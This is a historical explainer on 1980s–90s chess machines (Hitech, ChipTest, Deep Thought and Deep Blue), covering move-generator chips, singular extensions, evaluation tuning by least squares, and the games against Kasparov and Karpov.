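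Adding knowledge in hardware was also slow. After learning more about how the pattern recognisers worked, the team decided to rebuild them, and building, installing and debugging the new ones took about a year. Between July 1986 and July 1988, Hitech's rating rose by only 46 points. Berliner noted that by then a single chip could reach six times Hitech's speed, which is worth one ply, or about 200 rating points by the usual rule.

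The strongest evidence against putting knowledge first came from Deep Thought, a machine built at the same university. In May 1988 Berliner told Time that Hitech was "two orders of magnitude smarter" than any other chess computer. Later that month, Hitech scored 3.5 points out of six at the Fredkin Masters Open in Pittsburgh, which he called mediocre. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that Deep Thought tied for second at the tournament, ahead of Hitech. According to Hyatt, Deep Thought's evaluation came from Belle's, so its main advantage was not better chess knowledge. It was later rated more than 240 points above Hitech.

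Deep Thought owed part of its strength to singular extensions, a technique that searches deeper where one move is clearly better than all the alternatives. But Murray Campbell, who worked on both machines, had added the same method to Hitech by the summer of 1988. Deep Thought won the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, where Hitech scored 3.5 points out of five. Six months later the two tied for first place at the North American championship, after Deep Thought lost a game to the chess computer Mephisto.

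## How did ChipTest and Deep Thought reach grandmaster strength with a one-chip move generator?

Belle's move generator took up three circuit boards, and Hitech's used 64 chips. In June 1985, a month after Hitech won its first tournament, a Carnegie Mellon graduate student named Feng-hsiung Hsu concluded that he could fit a move generator on a single chip. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a service called MOSIS that manufactured chips for universities. MOSIS could not make features smaller than three microns, so Hsu needed a compact design.

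### Belle's generator without the stack

Hsu started from Belle's design, which needed far less storage than Hitech's. Belle's signals also pass mostly between neighbouring squares, so most of the wires can be short.

The size of Belle's stack of masks was a problem, however. The stack held 4,096 bits, or 8,192 if Belle used two bits per square, as Hsu describes. At six transistors per bit, a common figure for fast memory, it would have needed about 25,000 or 49,000 transistors, compared with 35,925 in the whole of Hsu's finished chip.

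He therefore replaced the stack with the decoder, which works out the masks from the last move tried. The machine has to store that move anyway to take it back. In the position from Belle's 1978 game, if the machine last tried moving the bishop to d6, it must already have tried the less valuable pawn and knight, so the circuit blocks all three and the queen comes next.

*A two-million moves/s CMOS single-chip chess move generator* (Hsu, 1987) describes a chip that measured 6.8 by 6.9 millimetres and gave off less than half a watt of heat. It consisted mainly of 64 similar circuits, one for each square of the board, with fewer than 550 transistors each. After ten months of design and fabrication, Hsu connected the chip to a workstation to test it. Its peak speed was two million moves per second, ten times that of Hitech's 64-chip array.

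Like Belle's generator, the chip also produced illegal moves, and it had no special circuits for giving check or escaping from it.

Hsu planned a second chip to complete the computer. He expected the pair to be about ten times faster than the chess programs then on the fastest supercomputers. Cray Blitz searched about 100,000 positions per second, so he was aiming for roughly a million. Deep Thought later reached three-quarters of that speed, using 250 chips instead of two.

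### ChipTest in seven weeks

Thomas Anantharaman, a graduate student in speech recognition, had written a toy chess program that generated its moves in software. When he used Hsu's chip to generate them instead, the program became 500 percent faster and reached 50,000 positions per second, according to Hsu and colleagues. This let it search only about one ply deeper, because the chip could produce moves much faster than the workstation could use them.

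Hsu and Anantharaman decided "as a lark" to enter the 1986 North American computer chess championship, which was seven weeks away. They recruited two more graduate students, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk. Campbell, a former competitive chess player, worked on the evaluation function. Hsu turned the chip tester into a simple search engine, a circuit that could search several plies without further instructions from the workstation. They called the machine ChipTest.

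To finish in time, Hsu left castling and draws by repetition out of the engine. A circuit that stores only the pieces on the board can't apply either rule, because both also depend on the history of the game. A king may castle only if neither it nor the rook has moved, and a player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times.

The host program, which ran on the workstation, could apply the rules for both castling and repetition, so it searched the early plies and passed the resulting positions to the engine. If the host handled the first four plies of an eight-ply search, ChipTest could plan to castle on its first or second move but not on its third, and it could miss a repetition in the last four plies. But the engine handled more than 99 percent of the positions at hardware speed.

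Both the engine and the host program still had bugs when the championship began. ChipTest lost its first two games and finished with an even score.

### A game that neither program understood

At the same tournament, the programs Bebe and Lachex played for second place, and Lachex won by luck. The game entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at every turn. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, neither program's search showed who would win until they had played along the sequence, when both showed that Bebe was losing.

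An ordinary full-width search searches a forced sequence no deeper than any other line. Eight forced moves use up an eight-ply search, though a human player would follow them easily because there is nothing else to consider. Hsu proposed searching deeper wherever a position has only one good move, which he called a singular move. The team presented the method in 1988, and Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1990) published a journal version, *Singular Extensions*.

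Detecting that a move is singular is the hard part, because alpha-beta search saves work by not calculating exact scores for inferior moves. If the best move is worth +0.2, the search drops another move as soon as that move is certain to be worth less, without finding out whether its score is +0.1 or −5. A score of +0.1 would mean there are two good moves, while −5 would mean there may be only one.

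The program therefore needs a separate test. It subtracts a margin, say one pawn, from the best score, which gives −0.8. It then searches the other moves, less deeply than usual to save time, to check whether any is worth at least −0.8. If none is, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again more deeply. The deeper search may change its score and make another move look better, which can require more testing.

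The program applies this test along the expected line of play, where both sides make their best moves, and after finding a move that refutes the opponent's last one. The second case accounts for most of the extra work. An ordinary search stops at the first refutation; as bob (2015) writes in *Singular extension*, a forum thread for chess programmers, "when you fail high, normally you are done." To test whether the refutation is singular, the program has to examine about 37 other moves. If it searches them two plies less deeply, each takes about one thirty-sixth of the usual work, so all 37 together take about as much work as one move at full depth.

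### A trapped bishop

Suppose the machine is playing Black and considering taking a pawn on h2 with its bishop. White can trap the bishop by moving a pawn to g3, then bring the king to g2 and capture it. If Black doesn't interfere, White wins the bishop on the sixth ply. But Black can delay this by making threats that each have only one good answer.

| Plies | Black's move | White's reply | Plies left, ordinary search | Plies left, with singular extensions |
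|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Bishop takes pawn on h2 | Pawn to g3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3–4 | Attacks the queen | Queen to its only safe square | 4 | 5 |
| 5–6 | Threatens checkmate | The only defence | 2 | 4 |
| 7–8 | Gives check | King to g2, the only safe square | 0 | 3 |
| 9–10 | Any move | King takes bishop | – | 1 |

An ordinary eight-ply search stops with the bishop still on the board and scores the line as a pawn won. This is the horizon effect again, and quiescence search doesn't help because it is Black's turn and Black can leave the position as it is. With singular extensions, each of White's three forced replies adds a ply, so the search reaches the capture on ply 10 and scores the line as a bishop given up for a pawn.

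White's pawn move on ply 2 doesn't count as singular at first, because the search has not yet found that it wins anything. White's answers to the threats count as singular much sooner, because any other move loses the queen or allows checkmate within a few plies.

If both sides had only one good move on every ply, each ply would extend the search by another and the search would never end. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe how they later limited this growth by giving each forced move less than a full extension and by waiting to extend a line until it contained several forced moves.

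There is also a theoretical reason to search forced lines more deeply. The wiki cites a 1988 doctoral thesis by Günther Schrüfer on searches that score each final position only as a win or a loss. Some of these scores will be wrong. A position is lost only if all its moves lose, so if there are 36 moves, one wrong score is enough to make a lost position look won. Errors can therefore become 36 times as common from one level to the next. On the level above, if one winning move is misjudged, a position with other winning moves is still scored as won, but a position with only one winning move looks lost. Errors therefore become rarer as scores pass up the search tree only if fewer than one position in 36 depends on a single move. Otherwise, beyond a certain depth, a deeper search gives worse results. Chess programs did improve with depth, so most chess positions presumably meet this condition,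 but a long forced sequence does not.

### The 1987 title

Anantharaman programmed the extensions alone, because he was the only person who understood his code for the host. Hsu finished the engine's microcode. ChipTest now searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, and it won every game at the 1987 North American championship, including one against Cray Blitz, the world champion.

The tournament was not a clean test of singular extensions, though Hsu and colleagues write that the result ended the reign of "pure brute force." ChipTest was four to five times as fast as Cray Blitz, enough to search 0.8 to 0.9 of a ply deeper, and its team had also fixed many of the previous year's faults. The extensions clearly mattered in one later game, when the machine announced to a surprised master that it would give checkmate within 19 moves. That is 37 plies, far deeper than any full-width search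 could reach.

Other programmers had mixed results. In *Singular extensions*, another forum discussion, one programmer reports that the method worked as intended but reduced the search depth in every other line, and that the overhead could easily outweigh the gain. A version that needed less computation did better. In 2009 the open-source program Stockfish began to run the test only on moves that its transposition table already marked as good. Larry Kaufman, quoted in the wiki, thought this was the main reason for a large jump in the program's strength.

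### Two processors on one board

Deep Thought used the same move generator chip as ChipTest. Its engine was a circuit board with 250 chips and two chess processors, and the host program ran on a workstation. Each processor was hardly faster than ChipTest's, but better search control made it 30 percent more efficient.

By August 1988 the two processors together searched about 750,000 positions per second, or 700,000 in some of the builders' later accounts. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues put the speed of a comparable processor running alone at 500,000, so the second one added only 40 to 50 percent. The small gain is not surprising, because alpha-beta search often needs the result for one move before it can search the next. The builders don't label these speeds as peak or sustained, but the speeds are far below the four million moves per second that two generator chips could produce at their peak,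 so they probably describe actual searches.

Compared with ChipTest, Deep Thought gained less than half a ply from its extra speed and efficiency. It also had a much fuller evaluation function, with four parts in hardware:

- Piece placement scored each piece for its mobility and for how close it stood to the centre. This was the only part that came from ChipTest.
- Pawn structure scored how well the pawns supported each other, controlled the centre and protected the king.
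- A separate circuit scored passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns in their way and can advance to become queens.
- File structure scored arrangements of pawns and rooks on the same file.

The circuits looked up most of these scores in tables. Before each search, the host filled in nearly 40,000 table entries to suit the current stage of the game, much as Hitech's oracle chose its weights. This took long enough to make Deep Thought weak at fast chess.

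Hsu and colleagues describe only Deep Thought's move generator as based on Belle's, and they credit its evaluation software to Campbell and Nowatzyk. Hyatt recalled that the evaluation came directly from Belle's, but he may have been thinking of the move generator.

### Fitting 120 weights to 900 games

The host calculated the table entries from about 120 weights, such as the value of a knight or the penalty for doubled pawns. Programmers usually set such weights by hand. Hsu and colleagues believed theirs was the only major program to tune its own. They collected 900 master games and looked for the weights that would make the machine choose the master's move most often.

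The simplest method is to change one weight, search every position in the games five or six plies deep, and count the matches. If the number goes up, the program moves the weight further in the same direction. The team estimated that tuning every weight this way would take years. A rough calculation supports this. If 900 games contain about 72,000 positions and a six-ply search takes about a quarter of a second, each trial takes five hours. Ten trials for each of 120 weights would take about eight months, and the program would then have to start again, because the best value for one weight depends on the others. The team used this method only for a few difficult weights.

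Nowatzyk found a much faster method. The score of a position *P* is a sum of features, each multiplied by its weight:

E(*P*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub>(*P*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>(*P*) + … + *w*<sub>120</sub>*f*<sub>120</sub>(*P*)

A move in a master game suggests that the resulting position is better than the others the master could have chosen, but it doesn't give the true score of any position. Nowatzyk assumed a certain difference in score between the chosen position and the alternatives, then calculated the weights that came closest to producing this difference across all the games.

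For example, let the weight *r* be the value of a rook on an open file and the weight *p* the value of a doubled pawn, and assume the master's choice should be 0.2 pawns better than the alternative.

| Master's position, compared with the alternative | Difference in score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One more rook on an open file | *r* | 0.2 |
| One fewer doubled pawn | −*p* | 0.2 |
| One more rook on an open file and one more doubled pawn | *r* + *p* | 0.2 |

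No pair of weights hits all three targets. If *r* is 0.2 and *p* is −0.2, the third difference is zero. The method of least squares squares each miss, adds up the squares and finds the weights with the smallest total:

(0.2 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (0.2 + *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (0.2 − *r* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

At the minimum, a small change in either weight makes no difference to the total. This gives one equation for each weight, 2*r* + *p* = 0.4 and *r* + 2*p* = 0. The solution is *r* ≈ 0.27 and *p* ≈ −0.13, and with these weights the machine prefers the master's position in all three cases. Deep Thought's 120 weights give 120 such equations, which a computer can solve together. The whole calculation took a few days.

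In practice the program compared positions at the end of three-ply searches with quiescence search. New weights changed which positions those searches ended in, so the team had to repeat the calculation. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, but the number of matches with the masters' moves often kept rising for 20 or 30, so past some point imitating the masters more closely did not make the machine play better. When the team let the program tune whole tables, the results matched some accepted chess principles that nobody had programmed in, such as that advancing a pawn is more valuable near the centre.

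Hsu and colleagues claimed only that the tuned evaluation was no worse than the hand-tuned ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz. They thought the best commercial chess computers, after many years of work, still had better evaluation functions. In 1990 Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the method on Chinook, a checkers program, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, they produced nothing as good as their hand-tuned weights.

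### Results against grandmasters

In November 1988, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title. It won five other games, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles. Miles received the $10,000 first prize because machines could not win money. A year later Deep Thought beat Miles in an exhibition game.

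Campbell and colleagues call Deep Thought the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, for its win over Larsen. Hitech had beaten the semi-retired Denker two months earlier, but that was in a match, and Larsen was a much stronger opponent. The Deep Thought team won the Fredkin Intermediate Prize the same year for grandmaster-level performance over 25 consecutive games.

By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 5 points in 10 games (50 percent) against grandmasters under tournament conditions, and 12 in 14 (86 percent) against international masters, the rank below. Ten games are too few to measure its strength against grandmasters closely. If a third of them were draws, chance alone could have shifted the score by 25 percentage points in either direction, or almost 200 rating points.

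The machine's USCF rating, which also included dozens of games against weaker players, was 2552. Hsu and colleagues place this in the lower half of the grandmaster range. Its performance rating was above 2600 in the games after August 1988, when it reached full speed.

Speed can account for most of Deep Thought's lead over Hitech. Deep Thought searched four to six times as many positions per second, which adds 0.8 to 1 ply, or 160 to 200 rating points by the usual rule. Adding those points to Hitech's rating of 2405 gives 2565 to 2605, close to Deep Thought's actual results. Both machines used singular extensions by then, and Hitech's more elaborate chess knowledge seems to have given it little advantage. The same calculation from Belle's rating of 2250 gives only about 2420. Belle had no singular extensions, so singular extensions, better evaluation and more efficient search may each explain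 part of the remaining gap.

Grandmasters also became interested in Deep Thought as a training tool. Kevin Spraggett used it to prepare for his world championship qualifying match against Artur Yusupov, though Hsu and colleagues saw no effect on the result. Deep Thought did less well when its opponent had plenty of time. It lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that he had searched significantly deeper than the machine.

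The team also built versions with four and six processors. The six-processor machine lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov in October 1989, and the team then returned to two processors because of faults in the larger machine's experimental software. In February 1990 the two-processor version played an exhibition game against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. It played very well for 50 moves, then blundered in a drawn position and lost. Hsu and colleagues believed that a stable six-processor machine would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake. Tripling the processors would have added at most 0.6 of a ply, so they could be right only if the mistake lay just beyond the depth Deep Thought had searched.

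## What did Deep Thought's loss to Kasparov in 1989 show?

Kasparov and Deep Thought played both games on Sunday 22 October 1989, at the New York Academy of Art. The computer stayed in Pittsburgh and sent its moves by telephone to a terminal, where Hsu entered Kasparov's replies. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) reports that about a hundred people watched and that Kasparov received a fee of $10,000.

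Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, call the 1989 contest a "fast-play match." The first game lasted 52 moves and took two and a half hours, and the second lasted 37 and took two hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice* (1989). Each player therefore averaged about a minute and a half per move, half the usual time in serious games.

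The team used an experimental version of Deep Thought with six processors. Hsu and colleagues write that it was "capable of" more than two million positions per second, which is probably a peak. Newspapers reported 700,000 to 750,000, the speed of the usual machine with two processors. Even if the larger machine sustained three times that speed, it would gain only 0.6 ply, and halving the thinking time would take away 0.4. Kasparov therefore faced a machine that searched at most about 0.2 ply deeper than the one that had beaten Larsen.

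Deep Thought's builders did not expect to win and hoped at best to draw one game, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beating the Computer at CHESS*. Anantharaman saw some value in losing: "If you keep winning, you don't learn." Kasparov prepared by studying 50 of the machine's best games. Keene writes in *Deep end* that Kasparov found it could not cope with slow positional squeezes and played poorly in openings it did not regularly use.

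### A squeeze that took 42 plies

Peter Jansen, who relayed Deep Thought's moves in a later match, thought the machine came out of the opening of the first game with a fairly good position as White (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Thought 1989*). But on move 15 it exchanged its light-squared bishop, which Keene thinks it should have avoided. Its remaining bishop could move only on dark squares, where its own central pawns soon got in the way. After move 18 the machine's score still favoured White, but Keene already preferred Black's position.

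Nine moves later the board looked like this, with White's pieces again in capitals:

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  . p . . . . p .
6  p . n . r p . .
5  . . P p . q . p
4  . . . P . . . .
3  . P Q . B . . P
2  . . . . R P P .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Each side has a queen, two rooks, six pawns and either a bishop or a knight. Deep Thought scored the position as equal. Keene considers it strategically lost, because White has no way to become active.

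On its next move, the machine made things worse by advancing the pawn on b3, which had been guarding c4. No White pawn could attack c4 again. Kasparov's knight reached that square on move 37 by way of a7, b5 and a3. Meanwhile, Deep Thought moved its king into the corner and back, and Kasparov used the same two moves to advance his g-pawn.

Jansen writes that the machine detected serious trouble only at move 40. Kasparov then pushed his f- and g-pawns towards White's king, and on move 48 he won the bishop on e3. The team resigned for the machine four moves later.

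That capture came 42 plies after the position in the diagram. The rough method that gave a search depth of nine plies for Belle gives about ten for Deep Thought, at two million positions per second and a minute and a half per move. Singular extensions search deeper, but only along forced lines, and little in this game was forced until near the end. Deep Thought could have detected the danger in time only through its evaluation function, which evidently gave too little weight to the blocked bishop and the squares that Black's knight could occupy.

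### A queen for two pieces and two pawns

Kasparov had White in the second game and said afterwards that he "tried to crush it in the opening." Deep Thought moved the same knight five times in its first ten moves, which helped him. Keene calls the fourth of these knight moves, on move 9, "an insane attempt to grab material."

Kasparov replied by bringing his queen to the centre of the board. He let the machine win a pawn and attack one of his rooks, and used the time to bring his pieces towards the Black king. On move 16 he sacrificed a knight with check, and a bishop check on the next move forced the machine to give up its queen. At that point Black's rooks, king's knight and king's bishop had not moved.

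After the exchanges, Deep Thought had two minor pieces and two pawns for the queen. It was only one pawn behind by the conventional values, which count a bishop or knight as three pawns and a queen as nine. Jansen thought the position "didn't look all that bad yet." But Black's king was still in the centre and its rooks were out of play, and Kasparov won easily in 37 moves.

Deep Thought's search was at least partly to blame here. The machine lost its queen 17 plies after the knight move that Keene criticises. Many of the moves in between were checks, captures or direct threats, which singular extensions can follow beyond the normal depth, but the machine evidently did not search far enough to reject the knight move.

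### Could the bugs have changed the result?

Campbell told reporters on the day of the match that the machine seemed to have a bug and "wasn't looking at the right moves." In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues confirm that defects appeared in the experimental software for four and six processors. They don't describe the defects or blame them for the defeat. They call the result expected and the machine's play "rather disappointing."

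If the defects only wasted the four extra processors, repairing them would have added about 0.6 ply, or 120 rating points by the usual rule, and Deep Thought would probably still not have won a game. A bug that made the search skip good moves could do more damage at a critical moment, and might help explain the collapse in the second game. It does not explain the first game well, because there the machine misevaluated one position after another for about twenty moves.

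The six-processor machine was still strong. Three weeks later, in November 1989, it scored four points out of five at the North American computer championship in Reno.

### How much can two games reveal?

Before the match, Sports Illustrated rated Deep Thought at 2551 and Kasparov at 2795, a difference of 244 points. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues put the gap at roughly 350. The extra hundred points are probably because the machine's rating was on the USCF scale, which generally ran higher than the FIDE scale used for Kasparov. The team also thought Kasparov's study of the machine's games could have added another 200 points to his advantage, for a gap of 550.

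The rating formula converts these gaps into expected scores. The last column below also relies on the assumption that half of the machine's expected points come from draws.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Expected score over two games | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 244 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 350 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 550 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 88% |

Two losses were therefore a likely result at any of the proposed gaps. They are fairly good evidence that Deep Thought was not Kasparov's equal, but nobody had claimed it was. They can't show how far behind it was, because two losses are only 1.3 times as likely with a gap of 550 points as with a gap of 350, so the 200 points for preparation remain a guess.

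The score is even weaker evidence of how quickly chess machines were improving. Hitech, about 150 points weaker than Deep Thought, would have had an 85 percent chance of losing the same match 2–0, and a machine 150 points stronger than Deep Thought would still have had a 41 percent chance. The ratings are much better evidence. The best machine's USCF rating rose by about 300 points, from Belle's 2250 in 1983 to Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990.

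Deep Thought's next games against grandmasters were also too few to narrow the estimate. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it scored one point out of four at the Harvard Cup in Boston a week after the match, where each player had 25 minutes per game. That score corresponds to a rating about 190 points below its opponents', but the fast pace suited it badly.

### The draw that Deep Thought turned down

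On 2 February 1990 Deep Thought played Karpov at Harvard, with 61 minutes a side for the whole game. It was again running on two processors, but its evaluation function had improved. Templeton's *Karpov Beats Computer Champ* reports that Campbell rated the machine's chances of winning as "at best, one in 10."

Karpov, unlike Kasparov in the first game in New York, allowed a tactical fight. Valvo said of one early position that he would have thought the machine, playing Black, was doing better if he hadn't known Karpov was White. By move 31 Karpov had only five minutes left.

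*Karpov vs. DEEP THOUGHT*, Bedwell's eyewitness report, says that by move 38 the machine could have forced a draw. It declined because of a setting called the contempt factor, which made it accept a draw only when its evaluation put it at least 0.8 pawns behind. Such a setting makes sense against weaker players, who will probably make a mistake if the game goes on, but Deep Thought was playing a former world champion and lost a game it could have drawn.

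The team thought the position after 50 moves was still clearly drawn. On move 51 Deep Thought captured a pawn on h5 with a pawn that had been guarding f5. That left Karpov with two connected passed pawns, which stand on neighbouring files and can protect each other. They advanced with his king beside them, and the machine resigned on move 65. The team's article doesn't identify the blunder, but the capture fits Campbell's comment after the game that the machine "has had a problem with connected passed pawns in the past."

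Hsu and colleagues blamed the mistake on the lack of a stable six-processor machine. But Deep Thought had more than 30 of its 61 minutes left when it resigned. It spent the same time on every move it had to calculate, and answered at once when Karpov played the move it expected. If it had used all its time, it could have searched about twice as long on each move and gained 0.4 ply, nearly two-thirds of what the four extra processors would have added.

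Bedwell called the game the most remarkable performance by a chess machine to date. It shows that Deep Thought could reach a drawn position against the second-best player in the world at a fairly quick pace. But it is only one game, and a player rated about 300 points below an opponent will sometimes draw.

### Can the best players always exploit a machine?

Kasparov took his win as evidence that the very best players can prepare to exploit machines' special weaknesses. In a private message that Hsu and colleagues summarise, he argued that this was a general advantage, so a machine that searched a billion positions per second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He also believed that human creativity would prevail over calculation. After the match he said that chess requires "fantasy, intuition and some kind of prediction," though he expected machines to beat strong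 grandmasters within two or three years.

The claim about preparation is easier to test than the one about creativity. In December 1989 Deep Thought won all four games it played in London against David Levy, an international master who specialised in beating computers. The Spectator (1989) had described his method that March. He aimed for blocked positions without tactics, where a machine would drift into trouble it couldn't recognise. Kasparov took a similar approach in his first game. The Chessprogramming wiki attributes Levy's defeat to lack of practice and too many blunders, despite some preparation. Levy knew the machine's weakness but couldn't avoid tactical mistakes for long enough to exploit it, which is consistent with Kasparov's restricting his claim to the very best players.

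The same article warned that a stronger player with less experience of computers might be tempted into tactics and get lost in the complications. But Jansen writes that Kasparov outcalculated the machine in the second game, so his advantage in 1989 went beyond strategy.

Berliner tried to reuse that second game by preparing Hitech to play the same opening against Deep Thought at the championship in Reno, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1989* recounts. Deep Thought repeated its first five moves, then brought out its other knight instead of advancing a pawn, which took the game out of the one line Berliner had prepared. Hitech later had a chance to punish a weak move by Deep Thought, but it missed the right reply and lost.

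Builders can prepare as well. In February 1996, in the first game of Kasparov's first match with Deep Blue, the machine opened with the variation that Deep Thought had played in the first game against him in 1989. Chabris writes in *The Last Human Champion?* that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped to choose Deep Blue's openings, and that it reached a much better position than Deep Thought had and won. Deep Blue was also far faster, so better preparation was not the only reason. Kasparov still won the match, which suggests that he could find new weaknesses within a few days.

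### Speed and missing knowledge

The Deep Thought team drew a different conclusion from the match. Campbell said a month later that more speed was "an easy way to make progress" and that adding chess knowledge was harder. At 200 rating points per ply, a gap of 550 points equals about three plies. Campbell and Hsu had already moved to IBM to build a machine fast enough to search that much deeper.

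The second of the two New York games supports this plan better than the first. In the second, searching three plies beyond ten, with extensions along the forced lines, might well have led Deep Thought to reject the knight move that lost its queen. In the first, three more plies would have revealed the trouble around move 38 instead of move 40, but Kasparov's knight was already on c4 by then.

The team eventually accepted this. It built an interim machine, Deep Thought 2, with up to 24 processors that contained more chess knowledge than the old ones. Hsu and colleagues write that they learned from working with it to add missing long-range knowledge explicitly in the hardware. New weights alone could not make a chip recognise a blocked bishop if it had no circuit for doing so. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls that the project began with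 an interest in speed alone, and that the team realised how much chess knowledge the machine needed only when they were trying to beat Kasparov.

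## How did Deep Blue's chips and search work?

Deep Thought 2 played in public from 1991 to 1995, while Hsu designed the chess chip for Deep Blue. Deep Thought 2 used the same move generator chip as Deep Thought, but many more of them. Campbell and colleagues write that it started with 24 processors, although Hsu told the Computer History Museum that he had only 21 working chips for it. The team did not replace processors that failed. Hsu and colleagues report that a configuration with 14 processors searched 3 to 5 million positions per second and played at close to 2600 on the international rating scale, about 200 points below Kasparov.

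The machine won the North American computer championships of 1991 and 1994, and beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. In May 1995 it lost to a PC program at the world computer championship in Hong Kong.

Deep Blue's builders concluded that they had to add missing long-range chess knowledge to the hardware, and that a machine that searches more deeply should also be more selective about which lines it follows.

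The team's first lesson came from gaps in Deep Thought 2's evaluation circuits, which did not recognise, for example, endgames with bishops of opposite colours. In these endgames each side has one bishop and the two move on different colours, so neither bishop can challenge the squares the other controls, and the side with an extra pawn often can't win. Searching deeper helps little, because the stronger side just fails to make progress for dozens of moves. The team added a correction in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the software search handed over to the hardware. They kept it because the missing knowledge mattered more than these problems.

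The second lesson holds because searching a few forcing lines much deeper takes far less computation than adding two plies to every line in a full-width search.

Fotland (1998), in *Deep Blue chip talk*, summarises a lecture in which Hsu rated Deep Thought 2 at 11 plies and said that beating Kasparov would take 13. But Hsu did not think the two extra plies would be enough on their own, because a grandmaster who prepares for a match learns a machine's weaknesses.

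### A whole chess machine on one chip

Deep Blue's chip contained a move generator, an evaluation function and search control. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu considers the chip's speed less important than the amount of chess knowledge on it. He wanted to include every evaluation term in the chess books, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computers.

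The first chips arrived in September 1995. One lost a game to Xie Jun, then the women's world champion, because of a serious bug. A corrected version arrived in January 1996, a month before the first match with Kasparov. Hsu then redesigned the chip for the 1997 rematch. The 1997 version had about 1.5 million transistors on a square 1.4 centimetres wide and used about one watt.

Like Belle's, Deep Blue's move generator was an eight-by-eight array of cells that found a victim and then an attacker. Unlike Deep Thought's, it could also find checks and escapes from check directly. To find checks, it ran both halves of Belle's method at once. All the pieces of the side to move sent out their usual signals, while the enemy king transmitted as a super piece. A piece could give check from any square where two signals of the same kind met.

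In the position from Belle's 1978 game, White's king on g1 would send knight signals to e2, f3 and h3. Black's knight on d4 can move to e2 and f3, so the circuit finds two checks without examining Black's other moves. It also detects discovered checks, in which a piece moves out of the way of a rook, bishop or queen behind it.

These additions were mainly for the quiescence search. If the search considers only captures, a line can look calm one ply before checkmate. Adding checks and the replies to them lets the search follow the attack to the end, but a series of checks can go on for a very long time. The software therefore limited how many checks each side could give and allowed only severe ones, such as those that left the king at most one escape square. The chip could also search one ply further when the side to move had two pieces under threat, since that side can usually save only one.

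### Scoring a position in one cycle or eleven

Deep Blue's chip, like Belle, had both a fast and a slow evaluation. The fast evaluation took a single clock cycle and covered the pieces, their locations, and whether a passed pawn could outrun the enemy king. The chip also stored patterns from a few common endgames, such as rook and pawn against rook, so that it could recognise many of the drawn positions.

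The slow evaluation covered everything else, including pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Circuits for the whole board would not have fitted on the chip, so Hsu built circuits for one file and ran the eight files through them in turn. Each file needed three steps, but the circuits worked on successive files at the same time, as on an assembly line, so the last file entered after eight cycles and the total was ready after eleven.

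Some of these features were elaborate. Before a king castled, the chip calculated separate safety scores for castling kingside, castling queenside and staying in the centre. It then combined the three scores, giving weight to how safe each destination was and how easily the king could still castle.

To decide whether the fast score was enough, the chip estimated what the slow evaluation would add. It used a running average of its recent slow evaluations, since positions in one part of a search tend to resemble each other. If recent slow evaluations had added about half a pawn and the fast score was already three pawns too low, the chip could skip the slow evaluation. According to Hsu, only about 15 percent of positions needed it at realistic search depths.

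The chip's peak speed of 2 to 2.5 million positions per second is based on an average of about ten clock cycles per position. The slow evaluation, at eleven cycles for 15 percent of the positions, contributed 1.65 cycles to that average, or at most a sixth of the time. If every position had needed the full slow evaluation, the average could have risen to about 19 cycles, roughly halving the chip's speed.

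### Rooks on a file that is still closed

In the months before the 1997 match, Joel Benjamin played daily practice games against Deep Blue. He took moves back freely until he worked out what the machine was doing wrong. One day he showed the team a gap in the machine's knowledge of rooks.

Beginners learn to put their rooks on open files, which have no pawns, but the opponent usually does the same and the rooks are exchanged. Benjamin explained that a player who can choose when to open a file often does better to wait, put both rooks behind the pawn and open the file at the best moment. Hsu was still designing the new chip and added a bonus for rooks placed this way.

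The second game of the match shows how it worked. Before Deep Blue's 37th move, with White, the board looked like this:

```
8  r . r . q . k .
7  . . . . . . p .
6  . . . b . p . p
5  . p . P p P . .
4  . P p . . . . .
3  . . P . . . . P
2  R . B . . Q P .
1  R . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

For each file, the chip looks up one value for White's rooks and one for Black's. The answers to five questions determine which entry it reads.

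| Question | Possible answers | White's rooks on the a-file |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on the file? | 2 | No |
| What keeps the rooks from the far end? | 4 | Enemy pieces other than bishops and knights guard it |
| Does the player have a pawn on the file? | 2 | No |
| How many rooks are not stuck behind the player's own pawns? | 3 | Two |
| How central is the file? | 4 | Least central |

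Multiplying the numbers of answers gives 192 entries for each side. Each entry has ten bits. Six hold the basic value, from 0 to 63 points. The other four hold two multipliers for king safety, one for when the players have castled on the same side and one for when they have castled on opposite sides.

Suppose the entry for two rooks on an open file has a basic value of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5. On the a-file in the diagram, White gets 20 points. On the h-file, next to Black's king, White would get the same 20 points plus up to 30 more for the threat to the king. The chip reduces this bonus as pieces leave the board, and it is close to zero in an endgame.

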